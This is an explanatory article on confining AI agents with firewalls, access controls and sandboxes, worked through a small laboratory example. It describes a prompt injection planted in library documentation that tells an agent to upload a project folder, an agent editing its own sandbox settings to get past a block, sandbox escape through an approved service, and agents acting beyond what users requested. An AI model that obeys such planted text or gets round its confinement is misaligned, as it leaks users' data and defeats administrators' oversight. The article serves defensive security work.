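# Firewalls, access controls and isolated rooms for AI systems: can a user safely disable internal protections?

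## What protects an AI system, and who can turn the protections off?

In computer security, confinement means limiting what a system can reach and what can reach it. Most of the tools for confining an AI system are older than AI: locked rooms, firewalls (devices or programs that allow or block network traffic according to rules), permissions on accounts and files, and software that looks for malware. Some protect the outer edge, such as the door of the room or the firewall between a building and the internet. Internal protections work inside that edge, between machines or on a single machine. People may want to switch internal protections off because they slow work down, block a program somebody needs, or seem redundant behind a locked door. AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools, such as running commands or opening web pages, may also be able to switch these protections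 off.

### A small laboratory

Suppose a laboratory of a few people runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) so that anyone can download and run it. A locked room holds the server that runs the model, a workstation, and a machine that stores the laboratory's files, all connected by cables. Another cable runs from the room through a firewall to the internet, and the laboratory unplugs it for sensitive projects. A researcher uses the model for her work, and an administrator set up the machines and maintains them.

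The researcher also runs an AI agent on the server. This program passes her request to the model, carries out the action the model proposes (such as reading a file or running a command), returns the result to the model and repeats until the task is done. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the model picks its tools during the task, so the same written instructions can lead to different actions in a different context, and nobody has a full list of those actions beforehand.

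This set-up has four kinds of protection. The room restricts who can touch the machines and what they can carry in or out. When the outside line is unplugged, the room also has an air gap, meaning that it has no network connection to the outside.

A firewall restricts which machines may exchange traffic and over which kinds of connection. The laboratory has one at its outer edge and another between the server and the file store.

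Access control limits what each person, account or program may read, change or run. A sandbox restricts a single program further by running it without free access to the rest of the computer or the network. The agent's sandbox, for instance, gives it access to only one project folder.

Malware detection, which vendors sell as endpoint protection, blocks programs that resemble known malware or act suspiciously. It therefore relies on an estimate of what is harmful, whereas the other protections mostly apply rules that someone wrote.

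### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is an outsider getting in, over the network or through the door. Most computer security in the early 1970s dealt with this danger, according to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Defenders put a barrier around the machine and its authorized users.

Such a barrier does little to stop data or actions from getting out when the source of the trouble is already inside. A program might copy the laboratory's files to an outside address, or the agent might send a message to a stranger or change something on somebody else's computer. Anderson worried about malicious users, who have legitimate access and write programs to get at things they have no right to see. He concluded that the defence against them has to lie in whatever controls the running of programs. His argument applies even to an AI agent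 that isn't malicious, because the agent has legitimate access and runs commands that nobody reviewed in advance.

Anderson noted that computers on a network tend to accept each other's messages on the questionable assumption that the sending machine is secure, so a malicious user who controls one computer may compromise the whole network. In the laboratory, a bad program on the server would spread to the file store next.

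Agents combine these dangers. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* names indirect prompt injection as the primary threat to AI coding agents. In this attack, an adversary plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a code repository. The adversary never has to open a connection to the laboratory, because the researcher's own agent fetches the text as an ordinary download. The first visible sign of the attack may be outbound traffic.

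| Protection | Outsider getting in | Data or actions getting out | Trouble spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room | Keeps strangers away from the machines; stops network attacks from outside only while the line is unplugged | Stops people carrying disks out, if somebody checks; stops network traffic only while the line is unplugged | No effect between machines in the room |
| Firewall | Blocks unwanted incoming connections | Blocks outgoing traffic, if the administrator wrote rules for it | Helps only where a firewall stands between the machines |
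| Access control and sandbox | Limit what an intruder can do with a stolen account | Limit which data a program can read and whether it can reach the network | Limit what a program can change outside its own folder |
| Endpoint protection | Catches malware that it recognises | Catches some suspicious behaviour, but little that looks like normal work | Catches recognised malware on each machine that runs it |

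How much each column matters depends on what the laboratory has to lose. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, recommends keeping model weights on secure servers rather than local devices and restricting access by role, because somebody might steal or alter the weights. Theft of a published model's weights would do this laboratory almost no harm. Alteration would be more serious, because the researcher would go on trusting the model. Theft would also matter more if it involved the research data or a version of the model that the laboratory had trained further.

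Each protection in the table has gaps that another partly fills, which is the usual argument for defence in depth. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *defense-in-depth* as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across several layers of an organisation. People matter because even a strong access control is a poor layer if staff share the credentials. A second layer also adds less protection than it seems to if a single failure or a single switch can disable both.

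### Who may change what

The laboratory permits the researcher, the administrator and the agent to change different things. The researcher manages her own files and programs, and may adjust the agent's sandbox because some projects need a second folder. The administrator may change everything, including the firewall rules, accounts and endpoint protection. The agent may edit files in the project folder but should leave all settings alone.

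| | Project files | Model weights | Agent's sandbox settings | Firewall and endpoint protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | read, change | read | read, change | none |
| Administrator | read, change | read, change | read, change | read, change |
| Agent | read, change | read | none | none |

The bottom row shows only what the laboratory intends. An operating system grants permissions according to the account a program runs under, so if the agent runs under the researcher's account, it has the researcher's permissions and the bottom row doesn't apply. The security vendor Netwrix explains that on Windows, AI programs have no permission tier of their own. A program starts with the access token of whatever launched it. This token is the operating system's record of an account's identity and rights, and any further program the agent launches gets the same rights. NVIDIA likewise says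 that coding agents run command-line tools with the user's own permissions.

The agent can change the sandbox settings because the researcher can, although nobody decided to give it that ability. If she works from an account with administrator rights, which saves time when installing software, the agent has the permissions listed in the administrator's row of the table and may be able to rewrite the server's firewall rules too.

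An agent that has this power won't necessarily use it. But Netwrix notes that an agent's next action often depends on content it has just read, including content from untrusted sources, which sets agents apart from other privileged programs. Whoever wrote that content may then have some influence over settings that only a few authorized people are supposed to change.

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a separate account with fewer rights. The laboratory could set one up in an afternoon, but deciding which rights to grant is harder. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation can establish least privilege (the principle that each account or program gets only the permissions its task needs) when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will do.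 They also ask how to handle delegation, where an agent acts "on behalf of" a person, and how access systems can tell agent identities from human ones so that the records show who did what.

These questions are still open. The comment period on the draft ran until April 2026. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for AI), and invites more, but the page has no finished guide. NIST says in a related post that many of the problems have plagued identity management for decades. That is partly reassuring, because the older remedies exist and mostly still apply, but it is also a warning, because for all that time organisations have lived with accounts that have more rights than they need.

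### The reference monitor

Computer security has a standard for judging whether a protection can hold against the program it restricts. Anderson's report set out this standard as the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of permitted uses. The report draws the list as a matrix much like the laboratory's, with subjects (users and programs that act) in the rows, objects (things they act on) in the columns, and permitted operations in the cells.

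NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, lists the reference monitor as control AC-25 and explains why it must meet three conditions. It must always be invoked, or an adversary can bypass it. It must be tamper-proof, or a determined adversary can compromise it. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because a flaw they overlooked could allow forbidden access. The catalogue counts "processes acting on behalf of individuals" among the subjects, a description that fits the researcher's agent.

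The standard is demanding. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a reference page on the control, lists it in none of NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, the default sets of safeguards, so an organisation has to choose it deliberately. Anderson judged that the commercial systems of 1972 all fell short, and used a Honeywell machine to show how. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for essential jobs such as input and output, the program called on the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that check suspended. The supervisor could not itself qualify as the reference monitor, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Nor was the system tamper-proof, since teams who tried to break into it had repeatedly succeeded.

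Suppose the agent's sandbox keeps its settings in a file that the researcher's account can edit. The agent asks for a file outside the project folder, and the sandbox blocks the request. The agent then edits the settings, restarts its tools and asks again, and this time the request goes through. The sandbox applied its rules correctly both times, but it is not tamper-proof in any useful sense because the agent could change those rules. An editable sandbox can still contain accidents and errors, as Anderson observed of the controls in the systems of his day. For example, it will stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder by mistake. But the laboratory cannot rely on it if the agent is trying to escape, or if somebody feeding it text is trying to make it escape.

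An AI system's protections depend on whether the program they restrict can reach the enforcement point, the place where the system applies a rule. Pirch and colleagues provide something close to a direct comparison. They ran sixteen kinds of attack against four open-source agents, including OpenClaw and NemoClaw. OpenClaw is a popular general-purpose agent that runs as a user on the host computer, with no sandbox by default. NemoClaw places an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container, a closed-off environment that keeps the agent from reconfiguring itself. Five of the attacks tested sandboxing, including one that tried to change the agent's configuration. All five worked against OpenClaw. Only one worked against NemoClaw, and the attempt to change the configuration failed. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts, so a failed attack is modest evidence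 of safety. The difference between the two results is still large, and it comes from moving the controls out of the agent's reach without changing the agent itself.

A reference monitor also depends on other protections. Anderson's version assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that the machines are physically secure and that the lines between them are safe. The monitor enforces whatever the matrix contains, including any entry the administrator changes, so even a well-built monitor gives no defence against an authorised person's bad decision.

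### Off, excepted or out of scope

People call a protection "off" in three different situations, which carry different risks. For example, if the administrator stops the endpoint protection on the server because it slows the model down, malware checks stop for everything on the server, including anything unrelated to the slowdown.

He could instead add an exception, so that the endpoint protection keeps running but skips the folder with the weights, whose very large files caused the delay. A scoped exception like this, narrow and usually temporary, gives up much less protection. Anderson's report has a strict rule for the comparable case in a reference monitor. Programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. Few people who add an exception think of it that way. In the laboratory, the rule would mean that somebody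 has to control who can write to the weights folder, because the endpoint protection would miss any malware there.

In the remaining situation, the protections leave a gap that nobody decided to create. A firewall has no effect on a USB stick, and a sandbox around an agent's commands may not restrict its chat account. Pirch and colleagues found this sort of gap in all four agents. Each would send messages to people it should not have contacted, even NemoClaw, whose network filter blocked attempts to fetch arbitrary web pages. Eleven of the sixteen attacks worked against NemoClaw, most of them on things its container could not control. No switch or settings file shows such a gap, so an administrator will find it only by listing the ways out of the system and checking which protection covers each one.

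## How does a firewall decide what may pass?

A firewall is the protection to check for any way out that runs over a network. Computers send data across a network in packets, small blocks that each carry a header with the addresses of the sender and the receiver. A firewall sits at a point the packets have to cross and checks each one against its rules. The simplest firewalls check only the header. Others also keep track of earlier packets or read the contents, which allows finer decisions but takes more time and upkeep.

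### Addresses, ports and protocols

The most basic feature of a firewall is the packet filter. According to the NIST guide *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), it checks a packet's source address, destination address, protocol and direction of travel, and often its ports. It ignores the packet's contents. A protocol is a set of conventions for exchanging data. The most common one, TCP, sets up a connection before any data flows. A port is a number that identifies a service on the receiving machine. Web servers, for example, usually answer on port 80 or 443.

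In the laboratory, the agent has so far shared a server with the model. A firewall elsewhere on the network can't separate two programs on one machine, because the traffic between them never reaches it. Suppose, then, that the administrator moves the agent to a machine of its own. He also sets up a package mirror, which holds copies of the software libraries that programmers normally download from the internet, and a log collector, which stores records of what the other machines do. On the firewall between the agent's machine and everything else, he writes four rules for the connections that the agent's machine may start:

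| Rule | From | To | Protocol and port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent's machine (10.0.1.10) | Package mirror (10.0.2.20) | TCP 443 | Allow |
| 2 | Agent's machine (10.0.1.10) | Model server (10.0.2.30) | TCP 8000 | Allow |
| 3 | Agent's machine (10.0.1.10) | Log collector (10.0.2.40) | TCP 6514 | Allow |
| 4 | Any | Any | Any | Deny and record |

Many firewalls read such a list from the top and apply the first rule that matches. Rule 4 matches everything, so it blocks any traffic the first three rules don't match. This policy of blocking whatever is not expressly permitted is called default deny. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend it for traffic in both directions. They consider it safer than listing forbidden traffic because machines and applications keep changing, and nobody can list in advance every service that might appear.

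Suppose the agent needs a library for drawing charts. Its machine tries to open a connection to 10.0.2.20 on TCP port 443. The packet matches rule 1, so the firewall lets it through without checking any further rules.

The library's documentation contains a planted instruction to upload the project folder to a machine on the internet, at 203.0.113.50, and the agent follows it. This connection also uses TCP port 443, but its destination matches none of the first three rules, so rule 4 blocks it and logs it for the administrator. The result would be the same if the agent had mistyped an address, because the rule doesn't depend on why the agent tried to connect.

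Later, a program that the agent wrote tries to log in to the model server on port 22, the usual port for remote logins. The address matches rule 2 but the port does not, and a rule applies only when every field matches, so rule 4 blocks this attempt too. If the administrator had left the port out of rule 2, the program could have started guessing passwords on the machine that holds the weights.

Suppose the administrator is looking for a fault and adds a temporary rule at the top that lets the agent's machine connect to anything. The firewall is still running and still lists the old rules, but traffic from the agent's machine never reaches rule 4. The same rule at the bottom would have had no effect. Some products check all their blocking rules first, so he needs to know which method his firewall uses. Scarfone and Hoffman advise administrators to attach a comment to each rule explaining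 why it exists. Including a name and an end date in that comment would help the next person find and delete the temporary rule.

### Keeping track of connections

The package mirror's reply must also get through the firewall. It travels from port 443 on the mirror to a port that the agent's machine assigned to this one connection. A plain packet filter checks each packet in isolation, so it cannot link the reply to the request. The administrator would have to add a standing rule that admits any packet resembling a reply, and an attacker could forge such a packet.

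Stateful inspection solves this problem with a table of open connections. When rule 1 admits the first packet, the firewall adds an entry with both addresses, both ports and the state "initiated". TCP begins every connection with an exchange of three messages. Once the two machines complete this exchange, the firewall changes the state to "established". It then passes later packets in either direction if they match the entry. If a packet is marked as part of an existing connection but the table has no entry for that connection, the firewall discards it.

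A stateful firewall's rules govern which machines may start a connection. The model server can answer the agent's machine but cannot open a connection to it, since no rule allows that. The method is weaker for UDP, a protocol many computers use to look up names, because UDP has no formal opening or closing exchange. For UDP traffic, the firewall can only match addresses and ports, and it deletes its record of the traffic after a fixed time.

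Stateful inspection does not control what flows through an established connection. The agent's machine connected to the mirror to fetch a library, but it could also send the contents of the project folder over the same connection, and Rule 1 would allow it. Whether the data went any further would depend on what the mirror did with it.

### Reading the request

A firewall has to read the request itself to tell a download from an upload. An application proxy can do this because the two machines never connect directly. The agent's machine connects to the proxy, which checks the request against its rules and opens a second connection to the destination only if they permit it. In the laboratory, a proxy in front of the mirror could pass on requests for approved packages and refuse uploads.

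Some firewalls inspect contents without splitting the connection in two. Scarfone and Hoffman call these application firewalls and give the example of one that blocks the command for writing files to a server. Such a firewall can also detect a chat program using a port meant for web pages, which a packet filter would miss.

Encryption limits all of these methods, because a firewall can only inspect what it can read. Some proxies decrypt the traffic, examine it and encrypt it again before sending it on. The agent's machine then has to accept the proxy's certificate (the digital proof of identity) in place of the real destination's. Scarfone and Hoffman warn that data such a proxy cannot decrypt goes straight through to the application. They tell organisations to decide beforehand how to handle unauthorised encrypted traffic. For an agent with three known destinations, blocking that traffic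 is the sensible choice.

A proxy is also slower than a packet filter, and it needs a separate component for each kind of traffic. For kinds without a dedicated component, vendors supply generic ones, but these let traffic tunnel through, which loses most of the proxy's benefit. A proxy that decrypts traffic handles passwords and files in readable form, so it needs at least as much protection as the machines behind it. A small laboratory might reasonably use a proxy for web traffic alone and rely on stateful rules for everything else.

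### At the edge, inside and on the machine

The edge firewall is the easiest to manage because there is only one, but traffic between two machines in the room never passes through it. An internal firewall, such as the one in front of the agent's machine, filters traffic between two parts of the network. Neither filters traffic between machines in the same part.

A firewall that runs as software on a single machine fills that gap. It covers all traffic entering and leaving the machine, including traffic from the machine next to it, and some versions can allow one program to use the network while blocking another. But it runs on the machine it protects, and Scarfone and Hoffman note that an attacker who gains administrator rights there can disable it. An agent with those rights can do the same, so this kind of firewall is not tamper-proof against it.

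That weakness matters less when the firewall runs on the machine it protects. The file store's own firewall can refuse every connection from the agent's machine, and the agent has no account on the file store that it could use to change this rule. The laboratory would therefore do well to put the rules that confine the agent on a separate device, and to use single-machine firewalls to protect the other machines on the network.

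A separate device isn't always out of the agent's reach, however. Some inexpensive firewalls for homes and small offices support Universal Plug and Play, which lets programs on the network ask the firewall to open ports. If it is on, the agent could change the firewall's behaviour without the administrator's password. Scarfone and Hoffman call this a significant risk and say that most products that support the feature come with it turned off. The administrator should check that the feature is still off.

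Virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical computer, create another gap. Traffic between them stays inside that computer, where no outside firewall can check it. If the laboratory had put the agent and the model in two virtual machines on the same server, the software that manages the virtual machines would have to enforce the four rules.

More firewalls also mean more work. Scarfone and Hoffman say that putting one behind another is common and often useful but can be "troublesome". When a connection fails, somebody has to search the records of every firewall on the path. The person who writes the inner rules may also leave something out because the outer firewall already blocks it. If somebody else then changes the outer firewall, neither may block it. They suggest repeating the relevant outer rules on the inner firewall. Anyone thinking of deleting an inner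 rule that looks redundant should know that it may be there for this reason.

### Dividing the network

In *Zero Trust Architecture*, another NIST publication, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare a network behind a single firewall to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix freely in the boarding area, where everyone is trusted because they passed it. An enforcement point, such as a firewall, cannot apply rules to anything that happens beyond it, so Rose and colleagues conclude that the trusted area behind it should be as small as possible.

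Segmentation shrinks that area by dividing a network into parts that can reach each other only through a firewall. If an organisation has 20 machines on one open network, each can start a connection to 19 others, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. (The pairs are ordered because a firewall may allow A to connect to B but not B to A.) If the organisation splits the machines into four segments of five and allows no traffic between segments, each machine can connect to only four others, which leaves 20 × 4 = 80 pairs.

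| Layout of 20 machines | Ordered pairs that can connect | Machines that one compromised machine can reach |
|---|---|---|
| One open network | 20 × 19 = 380 | 19 |
| Two segments of 10 | 20 × 9 = 180 | 9 |
| Four segments of 5 | 20 × 4 = 80 | 4 |
| Twenty segments of 1 | 0 | 0 |

In general, *n* machines in equal segments of *m* have *n*(*m* − 1) pairs, so segment size determines both columns. The figures are counts of possible connections, and an intruder who can connect to a machine still has to find a weakness in it. They are also correct only if the segments are sealed off from each other, which real segments seldom are.

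Suppose all 20 machines must send records to a log collector in the fourth segment. The 15 machines in the other segments each need a rule for this, which brings the total to 95 pairs. A compromised machine in the first segment can now reach five machines directly. If the intruder takes over the collector, they can also reach its four neighbours, for a total of nine. Moving the collector into its own segment reduces that total to five. Isolation therefore limits an intruder most when it is applied to the most widely connected machines.

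The most extreme form of this approach is micro-segmentation, in which a gateway protects each machine or small group of related machines. Rose and colleagues present it as one way to build a zero trust network, where a request is not trusted merely because it comes from inside. The file store, for example, would require every user and program to prove its identity, even those in the locked room. Rose and colleagues call the most basic packet filters a very poor choice for building such a network, because the rules take a lot of work to administer and are difficult to adapt. A laboratory with six machines can get most of the benefit with less work by putting the agent's machine in a segment by itself, as the four rules already do.

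### Controlling what leaves

Egress filtering controls the traffic that leaves a machine or network. Scarfone and Hoffman explain that organisations have usually been more lenient with outgoing traffic than incoming, because their staff use a wide range of services on millions of outside machines. An agent with a defined job needs far fewer destinations, so an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations, is much more practical for the agent than for the people who work with it.

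The list can contain addresses or domain names. The laboratory's four rules use addresses, which work with any protocol and suit machines whose addresses stay the same. They work badly for large internet services. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the addresses of such services change, and that a single address may serve many unrelated sites, so a rule that permits the address permits all of them. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes for agents, but Scarfone and Hoffman made a similar complaint in 2009, calling the choice of addresses one of the most time-consuming and error-prone parts of writing a firewall policy.

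Filtering by domain name avoids that problem. An encrypted web connection normally begins with a short unencrypted exchange in which the program sends the name of the site it is connecting to. The firewall checks whether that name is on the allowlist before allowing the connection. It doesn't need to decrypt anything that follows.

This method relies on a name supplied by the program that the firewall is supposed to restrict, so Vercel's firewall also checks the destination address. Connections that never state a name need address rules anyway. Domain rules are also coarse. An administrator who permits a large code-hosting site because the laboratory keeps a project there also permits connections to every other project on that site. To allow only the laboratory's project, the administrator needs a proxy that reads the full request.

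Domain rules also depend on a lookup server, because a machine needs a site's numerical address before it can connect. The machine sends the site's name to the server, which may pass the query on to other servers on the internet. A machine that may look up any name can therefore send information out of the laboratory in its queries, even when all its other connections are blocked. The usual solution is to let the agent's machine use only one internal lookup server, which refuses names that aren't on the allowlist. The four rules as written don't allow lookups, so the agent's programs must use numerical addresses.

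Every machine needs logging and login services, so administrators tend to open them to all machines, and an intruder can use them to get from one machine to another. Rule 3 lets the agent's machine send records to one port on the collector, but the machine should not be able to read, change or delete the records already there. A login server confirms people's identities to all the other machines, so an intruder who controls it can pose as anybody. The administrator should let the agent's machine reach only the port for checking logins, not the port for managing the server.

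An administrator can narrow the list further by limiting when a rule applies. Tuttle suggests giving a sandbox access to package sources during a trusted set-up phase and withdrawing it before any agent-written code runs. In the laboratory, that would mean switching rule 1 on for an hour when the researcher needs new libraries. An empty allowlist can be dangerous because some systems treat it as permission for everything. A firewall should also fail closed, meaning it blocks everything when the protection stops working. The administrator can check for both faults by trying a connection that should be blocked.

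### What an allowed service can reach

Rule 1 permits only a connection to the package mirror. But if the mirror fetches packages from the internet on demand, the agent's machine can cause requests to go out to the internet, even though the laboratory's rules forbid it to connect there. The internal firewall checks the connection from the agent's machine to the mirror, and the edge firewall checks the one from the mirror to the internet. Both connections are legitimate, and neither firewall has a rule about the combination.

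The software company GitLab drew the same lesson from a 2026 incident in which an AI agent escaped its sandbox through an approved service. According to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access*, allowlists "are not equivalent to trust boundaries". An agent can attack the services it is allowed to reach. Older automated systems had this weakness too, but a blocked agent can look for another way to finish its task.

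An allowlist therefore needs a second list showing what each permitted service can reach and what it will do on request. The mirror could copy approved packages from named sources on a schedule, and fetch nothing else. The model server needs no internet connection if it only runs the model. If somebody later adds a web search tool to that server, the agent gains a route to the internet without any change to its own firewall rules.

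If the administrator relaxes the rules on the mirror, he also relaxes the agent's confinement, even though the mirror is a different machine and he may only want to fix slow downloads.

### "AI firewalls"

Several vendors sell products called AI firewalls, most of which examine text, unlike the firewalls described so far. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026), a testing laboratory's announcement of a trial, divides their work into checking what goes into a model, what comes out, and what the system retrieves from stored documents. The name can also refer to a network firewall that uses AI to recognise attacks. The Chinese news site 东方网 (Eastday, 2026) used it in that sense when it reported that a Huawei firewall had passed one of China's first tests of such products.

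A text filter of this kind is usually a classifier, a model trained to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. The filter blocks the text if that estimate exceeds a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) shows this trade-off in a small comparison of three open-source classifiers, tested on 15 prompt injections and 20 harmless inputs. Meta's Prompt Guard missed four of the attacks. ProtectAI's classifier missed one and raised no false alarms. Deepset's classifier caught all 15 but also flagged six of the 20 harmless inputs, a rate the researchers thought was probably too high for practical use.

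With samples this small, even the perfect scores are weak evidence. If a classifier catches 15 attacks out of 15, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. Larger tests can also mislead if their examples closely resemble the classifier's training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents a competing detector, argues that this resemblance explains reported false alarm rates below 1%. Classifiers with such rates may perform much worse on unfamiliar text.

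The laboratory's agent reads material that such a filter would have difficulty classifying. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combined set of defences interfered with 5.7% of legitimate retrievals. Most of these false alarms involved harmless text that reads like an instruction, such as technical documentation describing system commands, which a coding agent reads all day.

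Text filters and network rules fail in different circumstances, so there is good reason to have both. Rule 1 would let in an approved package containing a planted instruction, and no network rule would stop the agent from then ruining the files in its own project folder. A text filter might catch the instruction first. If it didn't, and the agent tried to upload the folder to 203.0.113.50, rule 4 would block the connection however convincing the text was. An administrator who dropped rule 4 because he had bought an AI firewall would be replacing a rule that always blocks this connection with a filter that estimates whether text is malicious.

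## How do access controls and sandboxes limit what an AI agent can do?

File permissions and any sandbox around the agent determine whether it can empty the project folder or open the researcher's other files. The operating system checks the permissions when a program opens a file. Firewall rules don't cover these actions, which take place on the agent's own machine.

### Who sets the permissions

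The owner of a file usually sets its permissions. The researcher can keep her notes private or let the administrator read them. An agent running under her account could open the notes to every other account on the machine with a single command.

Larger organisations save work by using roles. An administrator lists the permissions that a job needs as a role, then assigns people or programs to it. In Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, each role specifies the allowed actions, the kinds of object they apply to and the part of the system where they are valid. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out a reference architecture for AI agents on Kubernetes that gives them read-only roles by default. These roles leave out permissions such as reading stored passwords or editing roles, because an agent could use any of these to gain further rights.

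Attribute-based rules use facts about each request, such as who made it, which project a file belongs to and how sensitive the file is. The laboratory could let the agent read a data file only if the file belongs to the researcher's current project. To do this with roles, the administrator would need one role per project and would have to keep switching the agent between them. But someone has to keep the attributes correct, because a file with the wrong project label gets the wrong protection.

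Under mandatory access control, the administrator writes a policy that binds even the owners of files. On Linux, SELinux does this by labeling programs and files and listing which labels may interact, while AppArmor gives a program a profile of the files it may use. If the agent's AppArmor profile leaves out the notes folder, the agent can't read the notes, even if the researcher has made them readable to everyone. The administrator can still change the policy or switch SELinux to permissive mode, which records violations without blocking them. An agent with administrator rights might be able to do the same unless the policy forbids it.

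### Why fixed roles suit agents badly

Roles work well when an administrator can predict which actions a job will involve. A payroll clerk uses software with a fixed set of functions, so an administrator can decide which ones the clerk needs. But an agent with a command line puts together its own actions from very general tools. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues conclude that roles are insufficient for agents because untrusted text can influence the actions an agent generates. They recommend attribute-based rules for the agent's tools, with SELinux or AppArmor underneath.

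A role is also too coarse to separate a harmless request from a harmful one. On Kubernetes, a role that lets an agent change how many copies of a program are running can't stop it from setting the number to zero, which shuts the program down. Podala Narasimha therefore adds a check on the content of each request. The laboratory's permission to edit the project folder has the same weakness, because it covers both correcting one line and emptying every file.

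An agent can also get a permission for one step of a task and keep it for all the later steps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on confining such agents, one of which calls this problem "lingering authority". The proposed remedy is a token that the system withdraws as soon as the step is finished.

Delegation causes trouble when the agent has more rights than the person using it. Suppose a visiting student may read only the laboratory's public data, but the agent's account can read everything. The student could ask the agent for the private data. Podala Narasimha proposes giving each tool a token that names both the user and the agent, so that the tool does only what both are allowed to do. The student's request would then fail, and the log would show who made it. This is one possible answer to the delegation question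 that Booth and colleagues left open.

Letting an agent run any command except those on a list of dangerous ones is weak protection, because a command line usually offers several ways to do the same thing. A firewall's list of forbidden traffic has the same weakness. One team in Rashidi's review collected 1,709 such command lists from the code-hosting site GitHub and searched for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists had gaps, depending on the kind of bypass.

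Even well-chosen permissions can allow actions that nobody wanted. Another study in the review measured how often agents did things the user had not requested, over roughly 7,500 runs. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do. Nobody was attacking these agents, and they were using permissions they already had. Including that sentence in every request takes little effort, but it's only an instruction. Copying the project folder before each task gives better protection, because the researcher can restore the copy whatever caused the damage.

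### Four kinds of sandbox

The strength of a sandbox depends largely on what separates the program inside it from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and programs get access to them through system calls. If the kernel mishandles a call, a program may be able to take over the whole machine.

The weakest kind of sandbox runs the agent as an ordinary program on the host's kernel and restricts which system calls, files and connections it can use. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built one from standard Linux features. In their own tests on a single workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start time, and Redis, a widely used database, ran as fast inside it as outside, within measurement error. They also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and the sandbox followed its rules in all ten. The checks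 did not include attempts to break the sandbox, and it is not meant to protect against kernel flaws. The developers recommend a virtual machine when hostile users share one machine.

Containers give a program its own view of files, other programs and the network. They still share the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha warns that one kernel flaw is enough for a program to escape. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. Rashidi cites one, since fixed, in runc, a component of many container systems, that let a specially made container reach the host's files. Containers can also slow programs down. In Wang and Zheng's tests, a program took about 44 times as long to start in Docker, a container system, as in Sandlock, and the database Redis ran in Docker at about 76% of its normal speed. But in a separate test with small network messages, Docker added no delay, while Sandlock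 added about 35 microseconds per exchange because it had to check each message. The slowdown depends a good deal on what the program does.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs in user space, meaning that it has the status of an ordinary program. It handles the agent's system calls itself and makes a much smaller range of calls to the host. An attacker would normally have to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in what remains exposed of the host's kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some software-building tools don't work properly.

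A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it would also have to break the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Podala Narasimha offers gVisor and microVMs as alternatives without ranking them. Those who rank microVMs higher usually do so because the processor's hardware helps enforce the separation.

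| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What a flaw would expose | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions (Sandlock) | The kernel, and every file or service the rules permit | A kernel flaw exposes the whole machine | About 5 ms to start; no measurable slowdown for Redis |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel, and any shared folders | A flaw in the kernel or the container software exposes the whole machine | About 260 ms to start; Redis at about 76% of normal speed |
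| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The host's kernel, behind gVisor's own | A gVisor flaw exposes the host's kernel to attack | About 200 ms to start (not tested); running cost unmeasured |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware and hypervisor, and any shared folders | A flaw in the inner kernel exposes only the virtual machine; a hypervisor flaw exposes the host | About 100 ms to start (not tested); running cost unmeasured |

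The starting times for gVisor and Firecracker are rough figures that Wang and Zheng list for comparison. They tested only Sandlock and Docker, so the table can't show how much overhead the two stronger kinds add while a program is running.

Start-up time matters most if every command gets a new sandbox. For a task with 40 commands, Docker would add about ten seconds and Sandlock about a fifth of a second. If one sandbox lasts for the whole task, Docker adds only a quarter of a second. The laboratory could therefore use a microVM without the researcher noticing the start-up delay, although she should time her own programs inside it before deciding.

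How well a sandbox contains an agent depends on its settings as well as its type. Rashidi describes a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited known weaknesses that researchers had deliberately built into containers. A sandbox also does not protect anything the user shares with it, so an agent in a microVM with write access to the project folder can delete the project.

### Separating one tool from another

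A single sandbox around an agent doesn't stop the apps inside it from interfering with each other. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, tested a design that separates them. Each app gets its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program receives the user's request and passes it to the right app. Apps can exchange data only through this program and with the user's permission.

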